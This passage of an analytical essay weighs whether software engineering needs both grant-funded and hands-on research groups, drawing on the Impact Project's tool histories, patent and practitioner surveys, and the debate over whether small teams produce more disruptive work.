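For any given set of numbers, one way of working is best in the model, so the model alone does not support Yue and colleagues' case for a mix. If r_p were 0.5 throughout software engineering, every hands-on scientist would be publishing less than half of what they could, and the model would give no reason to preserve their way of working.

The simplest reason to mix the two models is that tasks within a field differ. A student may need years of mathematics before contributing to a proof about a program, while a team building a large testing tool can give a new programmer useful work in the first month. If so, r_p is low in one part of software engineering and high in another, and both models belong in the field. The numbers can also change over time, for instance if AI agents take over some of the research staff's work.

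Exceptional researchers have less reason to hire, because r_p compares staff with their own leader. Suppose a student is 30% as productive as an ordinary scientist. With the base case's time requirements, the ordinary scientist should hire the student. A colleague who is twice as productive has an r_p of only 0.15 for the same student and should work alone, unless that colleague is also unusually quick at advising or raising money. Differences of this size are plausible. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), which estimates productivity from how professors value money and time, found that a few researchers are far more productive than the rest. It also found that scientists often have considerably more or less money and time than would be best.

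Rahmandad and Vakili's appendix includes a case where a single scientist should combine the two models, because the university pays for some students through scholarships or teaching posts. The scientist doesn't have to raise money for these students, though they may have to spend part of their time teaching. Suppose there are two, each 15% as productive as the scientist and teaching for a fifth of the time. They are worth hiring, although students on grants would not be. If the other values stay as in the base case, the scientist should take both, spend 20% of the time advising them and keep 59% for research. Output is then about 4% higher than if the scientist worked alone. This scientist closely resembles the head of the small group in the essay by Yue and colleagues.

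Varied tasks, talents and sources of money can explain why a mix exists, but they don't show that it needs protection, because scientists who were free to choose would sort themselves into the right model. Protection makes sense if something is pushing them into the wrong one. Yue and colleagues suggest a possible cause, that universities reward grant income for its own sake. In the base case with r_p = 0.1, a scientist who hired four people to impress a promotion committee would lose 43% of their output, which would be a waste even if they cared only about the number of papers.

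The other possible justification for a mix of funded and hands-on groups is that a group's work benefits people outside it. A well-trained student is valuable to future employers, and a new idea may give other laboratories years of work, but neither adds to the scientist's own publication count. Suppose one group in ten is hands-on and comes up with the ideas that the other nine develop. If hiring would increase that group's own output, it has an incentive to become a funded group too, and the others will then eventually run out of new ideas. These outside benefits justify a mix only if they level off as hands-on groups become more common. If the tenth hands-on group were worth as much to everyone else as the first, and worth more than the papers it gave up by not hiring, the best field would have no funded groups.

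## Where lasting software practices came from

Yue and colleagues credit software engineering's 50 good years to its having both funded and hands-on groups. If they are right, the tools programmers use every day should come from both kinds of group. The available histories are only a partial test of this, because they usually record whether an idea came from a university or a company, but seldom whether the lead scientist did the work or managed the people who did. They are better evidence on a related claim, that lasting results came from a mixture of funded research and practitioner-led work. REST, for example, combined the two, since it had military sponsors and its author worked on Web servers.

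### Tracing products back to their origins

The largest attempt to settle how much research had done for practice was the Impact Project, which began in about 2000 under SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery. Its organisers, Osterweil, Ghezzi and colleagues, wrote in *The Impact Project* that most people seemed to think research had done little for practice, and that the argument rested largely on "conjecture and prejudice". They recruited teams of researchers and practitioners to study one area each. Nearly everyone worked unpaid, and the National Science Foundation and others covered costs such as travel and meetings. Michael Mahoney, a historian of technology at Princeton, advised them on method.

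Each team started with a practice that was already important and widespread, picked the leading products and traced their ideas back through standards, prototypes and papers to their origin. The documented chain was called an impact trace, and each link in it had to be justified. In the 2008 talk *Does Software Engineering Research have Impact on Software Engineering Practice?*, Wolf, one of the organisers, gave possible reasons for a link: a later work might cite an earlier one, implement it, borrow its concept or include its code, or a person might have moved from one project to the other. The teams looked for these links in theses, source code, market reports and the minutes of standards meetings, and they interviewed people who had been involved.

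One example from the study of programming languages concerns exceptions, which are unusual events, such as a missing file, that interrupt a program. The code that deals with an exception is called a handler. In PL/I, a language of the mid-1960s, programs attached their handlers while running, so the compiler could not check in advance that every exception had one. In 1975 John Goodenough argued that programmers should attach handlers to particular operations in the program's text, where a compiler could check them. CLU, Ada, C++ and Java all attach handlers in the text. Barbara Ryder and Mary Lou Soffa, who led the study, inferred Goodenough's influence mainly from the order of publication, which suggests but doesn't prove that Java's designers got the idea from him.

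Working backward from successful products also leaves out research that led nowhere. To learn how often research contributes to successful products, someone would have to start with a set of research projects and follow all of them forward. The choice of areas may have further exaggerated research's success. ACM SIGSOFT's *Impact Project* page lists reports on configuration management, programming languages, run-time checks, middleware and inspections, but none on design notations or reverse engineering, which the organisers had also planned to study, though the volunteers may simply have run out of time.

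### Version control and build tools

Version control software keeps every past version of a program's files, so that programmers can see what changed, undo it and work on the same program without overwriting one another's work. A build tool turns those files into a program that runs. The industry calls both configuration management tools, and customers spent nearly $930 million on such tools in 2003, according to the Impact Project's 2005 report, *Impact of Software Engineering Research on the Practice of Software Configuration Management*, by Estublier, Leblang and colleagues.

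The Source Code Control System (SCCS), which Marc Rochkind developed at Bell Labs in 1972, established the basic scheme for version control. It stored the differences between versions instead of a full copy of each, because disks were expensive. A programmer could lock a file while editing it so that nobody else could change it. Walter Tichy's Revision Control System (RCS), from Purdue University in 1980, built on the same ideas and made it easier to keep parallel variants of a file. CVS, which many open-source projects later used, began as a set of scripts on top of RCS. It replaced locking with merging, so several people could edit a file at once and combine their changes afterwards. In 2005 almost all commercial systems still relied on the techniques of SCCS and RCS.

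Make, a build tool, also came from Bell Labs. Recompiling a whole program after every small change wastes time, but a programmer who forgets to recompile an affected file will run old code. With Make, the programmer lists which files depend on which, and the tool rebuilds a file only if something it depends on is newer. Its author, Stuart Feldman, recalled in Eric Raymond's book *The Art of Unix Programming* that a colleague had stormed into his office after wasting a morning debugging a program whose bug was already fixed, because the file had not been recompiled. Feldman had lost part of the previous evening to the same mistake, and he wrote the first version of Make that weekend. Although he worked at a research laboratory, Make began as practitioner-led work does, with a problem he had met in his own programming.

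Estublier and colleagues drew up a list of contributions that had clearly shaped the tools on the market. Apart from the field's first international workshop, it has 16 entries:

| Origin | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Companies and their laboratories (10) | SCCS, file comparison, Make and a virtual file system (Bell Labs); change sets (Xerox PARC, then the product Aide-de-Camp); system models (the product DSEE); a virtual file system and development across several sites (the product ClearCase); version control organised by task (Bellcore) |
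| Universities (4) | RCS and merging (Purdue); automatic selection of versions and support for work processes (Grenoble) |
| Both (2) | Workspaces (Carnegie Mellon and Sun); version control over the Web (the University of California, Irvine, with Microsoft, ClearCase's makers and others) |

The list is therefore mixed, though companies contributed most of it. But those companies worked under very different arrangements. Estublier and colleagues describe SCCS, Make and Bell Labs' later file system as coming from a truly research-oriented setting, while the work on DSEE and ClearCase served products that had to sell. The line between research and business was blurred at universities too, since the Grenoble team sold its research system and behaved much like a company. So we can't tell from the list how much of the field came from practitioners.

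It also depends on a generous definition of research. To count as having had an impact, research had to appear in the literature and later in a product. The literature included patents and user manuals, so a company's own tool could count as research if its manual was public. Under that definition, it would have been surprising to find no impact.

Estublier and colleagues also recorded some failures, which are more informative than the successes. Researchers spent years developing ways to analyse the meaning of code so that only the parts of a program actually affected by a change would be rebuilt. Vendors of version control tools didn't want to support each programming language separately, and faster computers soon made the technique unnecessary for most programs. Elaborate models of how a system's parts fit together also failed, because programmers had to update them by hand. The makers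 of ClearCase and a rival product abandoned their own more powerful build systems because customers wanted compatibility with Make.

Change sets took longer to develop but were more successful. The idea was to store each change as a separate object, so that a programmer could assemble a version by choosing a starting point and adding, say, two bug fixes and a new feature. Academics studied and formalised this at length, but in practice many combinations did not work, and users did not want so much freedom. After almost 30 years, vendors adopted a more limited form that groups all the changes belonging to one task. Much of the academic refinement never reached a product.

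#### The dispute over credit

The team that wrote the report had seven members: the chief designers of two commercial systems, two academics and three people with experience in both industry and academia. Although they knew each other fairly well, they disagreed about the history of their own field. Estublier recounts in a sidebar to the organisers' paper that the researchers claimed credit for almost every idea and dismissed building products as "engineering common sense". The vendors replied that they had invented everything they needed, and that the researchers' concepts and designs were "engineering common sense".

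Wolf attributes this partly to incentives. Researchers advance by claiming credit for ideas, and vendors have reasons not to share that credit. The two sides also counted different things as contributions. Vendors would credit research with an algorithm or a piece of reusable code, such as RCS, but not with a concept. Researchers counted concepts and prototypes, and ignored the work of making software fast, reliable and easy to use. Both views are understandable in the case of merging. The basic technique came from published research, but vendors put so much effort into making it work for large projects that the original idea came to look trivial to them.

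After long discussions, the team agreed that both sides had needed creativity and gave up trying to decide which had contributed more. This was probably wise, but it leaves the most interesting question about the mix unanswered. The seven members were also judging their own work, since about half of the 16 contributions came from systems that one of them had helped to build, including RCS, DSEE, ClearCase and the Grenoble system. Including vendors guarded against bias towards universities, but none of the participants had much reason to say that the whole line of work mattered less than they thought.

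One of their findings should make us cautious about impact traces in general. Virtual workspaces let each programmer see a complete private copy of a project without copying all the files. Researchers had experimented with them before they appeared in commercial products, so a trace would naturally link the products to the research. But most vendors said they had not known about the early research and had worked out the solution themselves.

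In April 2005 Linus Torvalds wrote Git to manage the source code of the Linux kernel, and it later displaced most of the products in the report. Git is practitioner-led work, but its default method for comparing two versions of a file is an algorithm that Eugene Myers published in 1986 as an academic at the University of Arizona.

### Middleware

Middleware is software that lets programs on different computers work together. Universities look much more important here than in version control. Wolf's summary of the Impact Project's middleware study gives five main findings. Ideas took 15 to 20 years to get from first publication to wide availability in products, and people who changed jobs carried them most effectively. Almost all the ideas traced back to doctoral theses. They often crossed from one branch of computer science to another, and they did not spread widely without agreed standards.

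Transactions are a good example. A transaction is a group of operations that must either all take effect or all fail, such as taking money out of one bank account and putting it into another. Eliot Moss's 1981 MIT thesis dealt with nested transactions, in which one part can fail and restart without undoing the rest. Later in the decade, Graeme Dixon wrote a thesis at Newcastle on transactions for programs built from objects. He then joined the software company Transarc and wrote specifications that became part of an industry standard in 1994. Products from BEA, IBM and others brought the technique into wide use around 2000, nearly 20 years after Moss's thesis.

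The remote procedure call, which lets a program run a procedure on another computer almost as if it were local, moved in a similar way. Bruce Nelson described it in a 1981 thesis at Carnegie Mellon, then went to Xerox PARC and wrote the definitive paper with Andrew Birrell. Birrell later moved to Digital Equipment Corporation and co-wrote a 1993 paper that became the basis for Java's version. Wolf mistakenly writes in his slides that Bruce Nelson made this second move too, but the Nelson on the 1993 paper was Greg Nelson, a different computer scientist. Birrell still connects the earlier work to Java's version, but the mistake shows how easily a history built on people's careers can go wrong.

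The finding about theses also needs care. Anyone who follows enough citations backward will probably reach a thesis, because academic papers cite them and libraries keep them. The trace for SOAP, a format for messages between Web services, goes back through the document languages XML and SGML to IBM's GML, and then to Brian Reid's thesis on the formatting system Scribe. But IBM had started work on GML in 1969, several years before Reid began Scribe, so GML did not come from the thesis, though the thesis may have influenced what came later.

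Even so, the theses on transactions and remote procedure calls clearly mattered, and they bear on what Yue and colleagues say about training. Each student had an idea large enough to build a career on and took it to a company in person. A student who only carries out a professor's plan has less of their own to bring to a company. But the traces don't show how the students' supervisors ran their groups, and a thesis could come out of either a big funded project or an apprenticeship.

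The delay was longer than a typical research grant, which lasts three or four years, so funders could not have known before a grant ended whether the work would reach a product. Companies would have had the same difficulty. The work needed someone who would pay for it without that evidence, which might be an argument for patient funding more than for small groups.

### Code inspections

In an inspection, a small group reads a program or design closely and lists its defects before anyone runs the program. Michael Fagan developed a formal version at IBM, with set roles for participants and explicit conditions for starting and finishing, and published it in 1976. The practice came from a company, and researchers improved it afterwards.

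Much of that happened through the Software Engineering Laboratory, a partnership between NASA, the University of Maryland and a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation. The laboratory collected data from real flight software projects. Victor Basili and colleagues also developed perspective-based reading, in which each reader examines a document from the standpoint of someone who will use it. A reader playing the tester, for example, tries to write test cases from a requirements document and notices where it is too vague to test.

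In their sidebar to Osterweil and colleagues' paper, Dieter Rombach and Marcus Ciolkowski report that successful organisations such as IBM, Motorola, the insurer Allianz and the NASA laboratory found up to 95% of defects before testing. The cost of new code fell by 50% overall, and delivery times fell by up to 50%. These are the best results from organisations chosen for their success, and Rombach and Ciolkowski say that reported effects vary widely. The successful companies also constantly measured and adjusted their work, so inspections alone may not explain these results. A later review misreported the 95% detection rate as a 95% increase in detection.

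The researchers mostly added a way to find out which kinds of inspection worked. A company can find this out for itself, but it has little reason to publish the answer for its competitors. NASA's laboratory could do this research because academics had access to working projects for many years and the agency kept funding it. The laboratory is about as close as these cases come to the long-term action research that Yue and colleagues find lacking.

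### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means giving a program large amounts of random or malformed input to see if it crashes. It began in 1988, when Barton Miller, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was connected to the university's computers by telephone during a storm. Noise on the line added stray characters to his commands, and he was surprised at how many standard Unix programs crashed as a result. He set the problem as a project for a graduate class in operating systems.

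In 1990 Miller published the results with two students, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So. They had tested almost 90 programs on seven versions of Unix, and crashed between a quarter and a third of the programs on each version. The causes were often basic errors, such as not checking whether an input fit in the memory set aside for it. This was cheap, hands-on research by a professor and a few students with a simple tool.

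If a program first checks that a file starts with a particular four bytes, a purely random file will pass about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a fuzzer that uses random input will hardly ever test anything beyond that check. In 2013 Michał Zalewski, a security engineer at Google, released a tool called AFL that often gets round this problem. AFL records which branches of the program each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches a new one, and makes further random changes to it. If the program checks the four bytes one at a time, AFL can get them right one at a time, which takes on the order of a thousand tries. In his notes on the tool's history, Zalewski mainly credits experiments from 2007 by Tavis Ormandy, another security engineer.

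Google then made fuzzing routine. Since 2016, its OSS-Fuzz service has continuously run AFL-style tools on important open-source software at the company's expense. By 2025, Google reported that the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects. Academics meanwhile returned to the subject. In 2016, Marcel Böhme and colleagues found a way to direct more of AFL's testing to rarely visited parts of a program, and the volunteers who maintain AFL's successor adopted the method.

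Fuzzing is probably the best single example to support the premise that a field needs several ways of working. A class could find the problem but could not have paid to test 1,000 projects around the clock, and a service on that scale made sense only after someone had shown that the method worked. The later stages may not have depended on Miller's paper, since people had tried random testing before 1988 and security engineers had their own reasons to feed programs bad input.

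### Test-driven development

Kent Beck was a programmer and consultant with no research programme. In 1994 he described a small framework for writing unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of a larger program. In 1997 he and Erich Gamma wrote a version for Java, called JUnit, and similar tools soon appeared for most other programming languages. Beck also promoted using them for test-driven development, in which the programmer writes a test that fails, then just enough code to make it pass, and then tidies up the code before writing the next test.

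Academics later studied whether this helped. In 2003, Boby George and Laurie Williams reported an experiment with 24 professional programmers working in pairs. The pairs using test-driven development passed 18% more of the experimenters' tests but took 16% longer. But most of the other pairs had barely written any tests of their own, so the experiment may only show that testing is better than not testing.

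In 2005, Hakan Erdogmus and colleagues had two groups of students write tests, one before the code and the other after it. Those who wrote tests first wrote more of them, but their programs were no better on average. Studies inside companies have been more favourable to writing tests first. Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues compared four teams at Microsoft and IBM that did so with similar teams that did not, and found that the four teams' code had 40% to 90% fewer defects before release. Managers estimated that development had taken 15% to 35% longer. But the researchers had not assigned teams to the method at random, and a team that chooses a demanding method may be more careful anyway.

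In 2017, Davide Fucci and colleagues offered a plausible way to reconcile these results, after recording how 39 professionals worked. Those who worked in short, even steps tended to get better results, and whether they wrote the test or the code first made no important difference. If that is right, Beck's method helps some people because it gets them to work in short, even steps, rather than because they write the tests first.

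Unit testing became a lasting practice without these experiments, and no funded project was needed to invent it. The experiments did separate the useful part of the method from the rest, which neither Beck nor the companies using it had managed to do.

### Patents and practitioners' opinions

Individual histories can be criticized as hand-picked. Kotti, Gousios and Spinellis (2022), in *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice*, avoided this by starting with 11,419 papers published by ICSE and three leading journals between 1975 and 2017. They searched the references of software engineering patents for these papers and found that 4,354 patents together cited 1,690 of them.

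About 15% of the papers had attracted at least one patent citation, which is respectable for academic work. But of the 304,368 patents Kotti and colleagues had identified in the field, only 1.4% cited any of these papers, and even the most popular paper appeared in just 45. Neither percentage measures use very well. A patent may cite a paper only to explain how the invention differs from it, and programmers can use an idea for decades without patenting anything, so patent citations would hardly reflect the use of unit testing.

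Academic success was a poor guide to patent citations. Among the papers that patents cited, patent citations had a correlation of only 0.25 with academic citations and 0.07 with academic awards. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.) Universities that promote people for highly cited papers are therefore not selecting very strongly for practical influence, at least as measured by patent citations.

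Kotti and colleagues also surveyed researchers who were first author on the most cited and prize-winning papers. About a quarter of those contacted replied, and these 125 researchers gave 165 responses about individual papers. They reported wide practical impact for 29% of the papers, some impact for 40% and none for 21%, and did not know for the rest. These results probably overstate the field's practical impact, because the papers were among its most successful and were judged by their own authors.

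The researchers' explanations for failure are more useful, because they had less reason to exaggerate them. Some said their tools were immature, rested on wrong assumptions, or had not been maintained after publication. Others blamed the cost of putting the work into practice, or companies that thought their existing methods were good enough. A few thought their work needed more time. Kotti and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles were a lack of funding and solutions that cost more than they were worth. More money would help with the lack of funding and with maintenance, but it would not help a tool that nobody needs.

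Some evidence supports Yue and colleagues' view of action research. Researchers who had used the method reported practical impact for 16 of 18 papers, the highest rate of any method listed, compared with 32 of 48 for experiments. This is weak evidence at best, because it covers only 18 papers and because researchers who have worked inside a company are more likely to know whether the company used their results.

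In *How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Engineering Research* (2015), Lo, Nagappan and Zimmermann summarized 571 recent ICSE and FSE papers in a sentence or two each and invited 3,000 Microsoft employees to rate them. The 512 who replied gave 17,913 ratings, of which 71% were "essential" or "worthwhile", though only 20% were "essential".

The 71% excludes the 15% of ratings in which people said they did not understand the summary. Including them lowers the favourable share to about 60%. Only 17% of the people invited took part, and those interested in research may have been more willing. The most experienced quarter rated 64% of the ideas favourably and 14% as essential, compared with 75% and 23% among the least experienced. As in the patent study, academic citations did not help predict what practitioners would value.

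The main difficulty is that people can call an idea worthwhile without having to use it. Lo and colleagues deliberately did not ask whether people would adopt the ideas, because adoption depends on so much besides the research. Carver, Dieste and colleagues (2016), in *How practitioners perceive the relevance of ESEM research*, reached a similarly positive conclusion about papers from a more specialised conference. But in the interviews in Third Bit's *How Do Actual Software Engineers Perceive Software Engineering Research?* (2011), most of the practitioners found the research goals unappealing or useless. One, who was about to become an academic, expected former colleagues to laugh and then stop listening. The positive and negative results may be compatible, since an engineer can approve of a one-sentence description of a better debugger and still think, from experience, that the field rarely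 delivers one.

In *It Will Never Work in Theory*, Wilson, Aranda and colleagues (2024) describe trying for more than a decade to make useful findings known to practitioners, through 381 blog posts and three sets of short talks. A typical post drew 50 to 100 visits, and they concluded that they had not brought researchers and practitioners any closer together. They accept that research has improved programmers' tools, and point out that every modern programming environment uses techniques from research on analysing code. Programmers may therefore benefit a good deal from research without reading any of it, which would explain why they give it so little credit.

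### The case that industry did most of it

Several prominent software engineering researchers think their own field deserves little credit for lasting practices. In *The Software Engineering Research Paradox* (2026), Mockus, Rigby and Abreu write that the innovations that really mattered "almost exclusively originate in industry". They give three examples from the past two decades: Facebook's React, a widely used tool for building web pages; Google's site reliability engineering, a way of running large services; and GitHub's pull requests, which programmers use to propose changes to each other's code. None first appeared at the field's conferences or in its journals.

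These are good examples, but there are only three of them, and Mockus and colleagues present no systematic count. An innovation's ideas may also have come from somewhere other than where it was first published. React treats a Web page largely as the output of functions applied to data, and a full trace would probably lead to functional programming, which academics developed over decades. It may be fair to give software engineering conferences no credit for that work, since it belongs to another branch of computer science. The middleware traces also crossed between branches, running through research on databases, networks and programming languages.

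The disagreement with the Impact Project may arise partly because the two cover different periods. The project traced products from before about 2007 and ideas that were often much older, while Mockus and colleagues write about the years since. Both could be right if universities used to contribute more than they do now. Kotti and colleagues lean toward this view, noting that today's popular development tools come from industry and that the research foundations of some older ones are many decades old. But if ideas still take 15 to 20 years to reach products, much of the academic work of the 2010s has not had time to do so.

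In *The other impediment to software engineering research*, Meyer credits many of the advances since the 1970s to four sources outside universities: start-up companies, industrial research laboratories, independent consultants who write books, and independent programmers who start open-source projects. He calls the academic contribution "honorable but limited". The cases above fit the list well. SCCS and Make came from a laboratory, test-driven development from a consultant, and Git from a programmer. Meyer's list is more helpful than the single word "industry" because it separates Bell Labs, which paid scientists to do research, from Beck and Torvalds, who needed tools for their own work.

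Meyer thinks academics contribute little because they can't build serious software. Funding agencies will pay for technicians in a physics laboratory, he writes, but when a computer scientist asks for a programmer, that is the first item they cut. He also insists that researchers should write programs themselves, because otherwise they will not understand the problems. He wants to combine the hands-on and funded models, with a lead scientist who programs and a paid staff to help.

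Sommerville (2022) is gloomier. In *The Underwhelming Impact of Software Engineering Research*, he looks back on a career of more than 30 years and writes that the field has delivered little of substance. He blames short-term projects, research on small problems whose solutions don't scale to large systems, and competition that favours people who already have funding. Most of this agrees with Yue and colleagues, but Sommerville also blames funders for insisting on collaboration with industry. In his experience, companies wanted quick results, gave the joint projects too few staff and cancelled them at short notice.

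Mockus and colleagues propose nearly the opposite. They want authors to document the influence their work has already had, and the main conferences to select papers partly on that basis. Such a rule might have favored Make, which was useful almost at once, but Moss's thesis on nested transactions would have had no influence to document for years. To get both kinds of result, a field can't use early adoption as its main test. This is perhaps the most practical reason in the histories for keeping different kinds of research going.

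The traces can't show that the mix was necessary, because nobody can observe the same 50 years without it. Wolf remarks that people have a good idea more than once, and vendors did reinvent virtual workspaces. If Purdue had never produced RCS, some company would probably have improved on SCCS before long. It is harder to say who else would have spent years on nested transactions in 1981, or run careful experiments on a method that programmers had already adopted. Without universities or without practitioners, some tools would probably have arrived a few years later and others not at all, but we can't tell from the traces which ones.

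## Whether small teams produce more original work

Histories of individual tools can't show whether small teams are more original in general. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, *Nature*, 2019), which Yue and colleagues cite for that claim, covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. It concludes that small teams tend to "disrupt" their fields while large teams develop existing ideas, but researchers who study citations still disagree about this.

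### The disruption index

Wu and colleagues measured originality with an index that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had devised for patents. The reasoning is that if a paper replaces its sources, later authors will cite the paper and stop citing the sources. If it extends them, later authors will cite both. The formula is:

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

- n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
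- n_j is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

D runs from −1 for a paper that only develops earlier work to 1 for one that completely displaces it.

Suppose one paper proposes a new way to find bugs. Later, 70 papers cite it but none of its sources, 10 cite it along with at least one of its sources, and 20 cite only the sources. Its score is (70 − 10) / 100 = 0.6. Another paper speeds up an existing method, and its corresponding counts are 10, 70 and 20. Its score is (10 − 70) / 100 = −0.6. Both papers have 80 citations, so their citation counts don't distinguish them.

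The n_k term causes much of the trouble with the index. If the first paper had also cited a famous textbook, and 900 other papers cited that textbook but not the paper, the first paper's score would drop to 60 / 1,000 = 0.06, even though its idea would be just as original.

### What the 2019 study found

As teams grew from one member to 50, the disruption of their work fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software, according to AcaWiki's summary of the study. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an earlier version with a long supplement, gives more detail. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but their papers were 72% more likely to be in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams also cited older and less popular work, and their own papers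 tended to gain recognition later.

The percentiles make the effect look bigger than it is. Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny change in D moves a paper past millions of others. In the 2017 version, each additional team member lowered D by an average of 0.00027. At that rate, going from one author to ten lowers it by about 0.002, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Original people may prefer small teams, so Wu and colleagues also compared researchers with themselves. In the publication records of 88,863 researchers, D fell by 0.00018 per additional member when the same person moved to a larger team. About two thirds of the effect therefore remained, and controlling for each article's topic hardly changed this. But the same person may choose a small team for a speculative idea and a large one for a follow-up study. The type of project would then explain the difference, and making the team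 smaller would not make the follow-up more original.

The result also depends on which patent citations are counted. Both the applicant and the patent office's examiner can add citations to a patent. Wu and colleagues counted only the applicants' citations, because examiners tend to cite competing inventions rather than sources. This choice is reasonable, but with the examiners' citations, larger teams looked more disruptive.

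#### Software and computing

As the software equivalent of citations, Wu and colleagues used "forks", the copies that programmers make of each other's projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted project A as citing project B if one of A's main contributors forked B while working on A. Only 26,900 of nearly 16 million projects ended up in the resulting network, with about four links each, and 69% of those projects had the highest possible score. Scores fell as team size increased, across programming languages and for both small and large projects.

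The GitHub measure is weak evidence about originality. Programmers often fork a project just to propose a small fix, so a fork doesn't show that one project grew out of another. A project with no recorded sources automatically scores 1 if anyone links to it, which may explain why so many projects have the top score. Even a perfect measure of GitHub projects would describe software development, not software engineering research.

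The evidence on research papers is no more useful here. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in 90% of disciplines. The only consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the study's data covered only journal articles. Software engineering is therefore in one of the few areas where the study did not clearly find the effect that Yue and colleagues cite it for.

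### Missing references and longer reference lists

The basic pattern is easy to reproduce, but researchers disagree about its cause. *SciSciNet*, which introduces a public dataset for studying science, shows the pattern in 48.6 million publications.

Missing reference lists are one possible cause. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, n_j and n_k are both zero and D is exactly 1, however routine the paper was. These gaps are more common in older records, and older papers tend to have fewer authors, so the gaps could make small teams look disruptive.

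Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, describe another problem, which is that reference lists have become much longer. The average article in *Nature* had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. A longer list usually means a larger n_k, which pushes D towards zero, as the textbook did in the example above. Petersen and colleagues point to a comparison between the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which scores 0.96, and the 2001 paper on the human genome, which scores −0.017. The first had two authors and six references, and the second had more than 200 authors and 452 references.

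Petersen and colleagues adjusted for the number of references and citations in 7.8 million articles and found that team size had a tiny effect, which became positive for teams of eight or more.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that this analysis counted only citations from a paper's first five years, which is unfair to small teams if their work takes longer to catch on. They reproduced the positive effect of team size with a five-year window and found that it turned negative with windows of ten years or more. The effect also reversed when they scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over five years and over 20. This is a good answer to the charge that the original effect came entirely from longer reference lists, since they still adjusted for references.

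Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested whether larger teams produce less disruptive work, using 320 combinations of index, citation window and statistical controls. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 69% of them. The researchers then dropped the versions they thought indefensible, such as those that used a five-year window or did not compare authors with themselves. Of the 60 that remained, 58 showed the same significant effect, and none showed the opposite.

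But the effect was very small. On average, a paper by seven authors scored about 5% of a standard deviation lower than a paper by two. The gap between a typical author and one in the top 10% for disruption was about 30% of a standard deviation, so who is on the team matters far more than its size. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that small and large teams contribute about equally. Their sample was almost entirely from the natural sciences and medicine, with 1% from engineering.

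### The opposite result

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, go further and argue that the original finding has the relationship reversed. They analysed 47 million publications and randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as long as those of single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size, even with a citation window of 30 years, so the length of the window can't explain the whole disagreement.

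Deleting references may have introduced a new bias, however. Suppose a large team's paper builds on one crucial earlier paper and lists 40 references. If 30 are deleted at random, the crucial one has a one-in-four chance of remaining, and without it the team's paper may look as if it replaced everything before it. A single author's paper loses no references. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which references remain as well as how many, and they present the exercise as a way to diagnose problems with the index, not to estimate the effect of team size.

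They also propose a new measure, 1D, which is the average of a paper's disruption scores against each of its references. By this measure, the mean score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The increase appears in all four broad domains they studied, including the physical sciences, where their database puts computer science. They argue for using 1D because it is much better at identifying papers that won Nobel Prizes and other honours.

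Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) respond with a good counterexample in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. In 1995, physicists first produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, from rubidium atoms. Davis, Wolfgang Ketterle and colleagues soon produced a much larger one from sodium, and Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Their paper clearly extended the rubidium result, and its D score is −0.55. But its 1D score is +0.61, because 1D averages its score of −0.59 against the rubidium paper with high scores against obscure papers on magnetic and optical traps.

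If N papers cite the new paper, a of them also cite a particular reference, and b papers cite only the reference, then the score against that reference is (N − 2a) / (N + b). This is negative only if more than half of the papers citing the new paper also cite the reference. If the new paper has 1,000 citations and the reference has 150, the score can't fall below 0.7. Highly cited papers therefore score well against nearly everything they cite, and a long list of rarely cited references raises their average. Larger teams tend to have longer reference lists, so 1D may be biased in their favour.

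Lin and colleagues then compared papers with the same number of references. Papers with several authors were more likely than single-author papers to be in the bottom 5% for D, which contains the most strongly developmental work. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas. It is weaker evidence that small teams open new directions, because a paper can stay out of the bottom 5% by scoring close to zero, as most ordinary papers do.

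An outside comparison gives little support to either side. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested eight indices on more than ten million papers, measuring how often each index scored a paper linked to a major honour above a randomly chosen one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Averaged over five honours, D was right 47% of the time, 1D 88% and a plain citation count 95%. Adding 1D to the citation count brought almost no improvement. The 1D index also rated review articles, which summarise other people's research, as more disruptive on average than original research.

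So 1D may identify prize-winners mainly because they are famous. Zhou and colleagues admit that prizes are a poor test of disruption, since committees also reward work like the sodium experiment. Neither the original finding nor its reversal seems secure enough to guide how a field is organised, and the most careful estimate of the difference is close to zero.

### What the index misses

Nobody has established that D measures originality. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, describe the evidence as mixed. They plan to ask immunologists which discoveries they consider revolutionary, then check whether the papers reporting those discoveries score highly on D. They have published the study design but no results yet.

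Authors also cite papers for many reasons, including politeness and habit, but the index counts every citation as a sign of influence. An index of research papers would miss some important work released in other forms. Git, for example, changed how most programmers work, but Torvalds released it as a program.

Work can be original by combining ideas that people rarely put together, as well as by displacing earlier work. In the 2017 version of the *Nature* study, Wu and colleagues looked for papers whose references came from unusual combinations of journals. Medium-sized teams, rather than small ones, did best on this measure. Unusual combinations became more common as teams grew to about eight people, then declined sharply, and teams of 20 did much worse than single authors.

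### Flat and hierarchical teams

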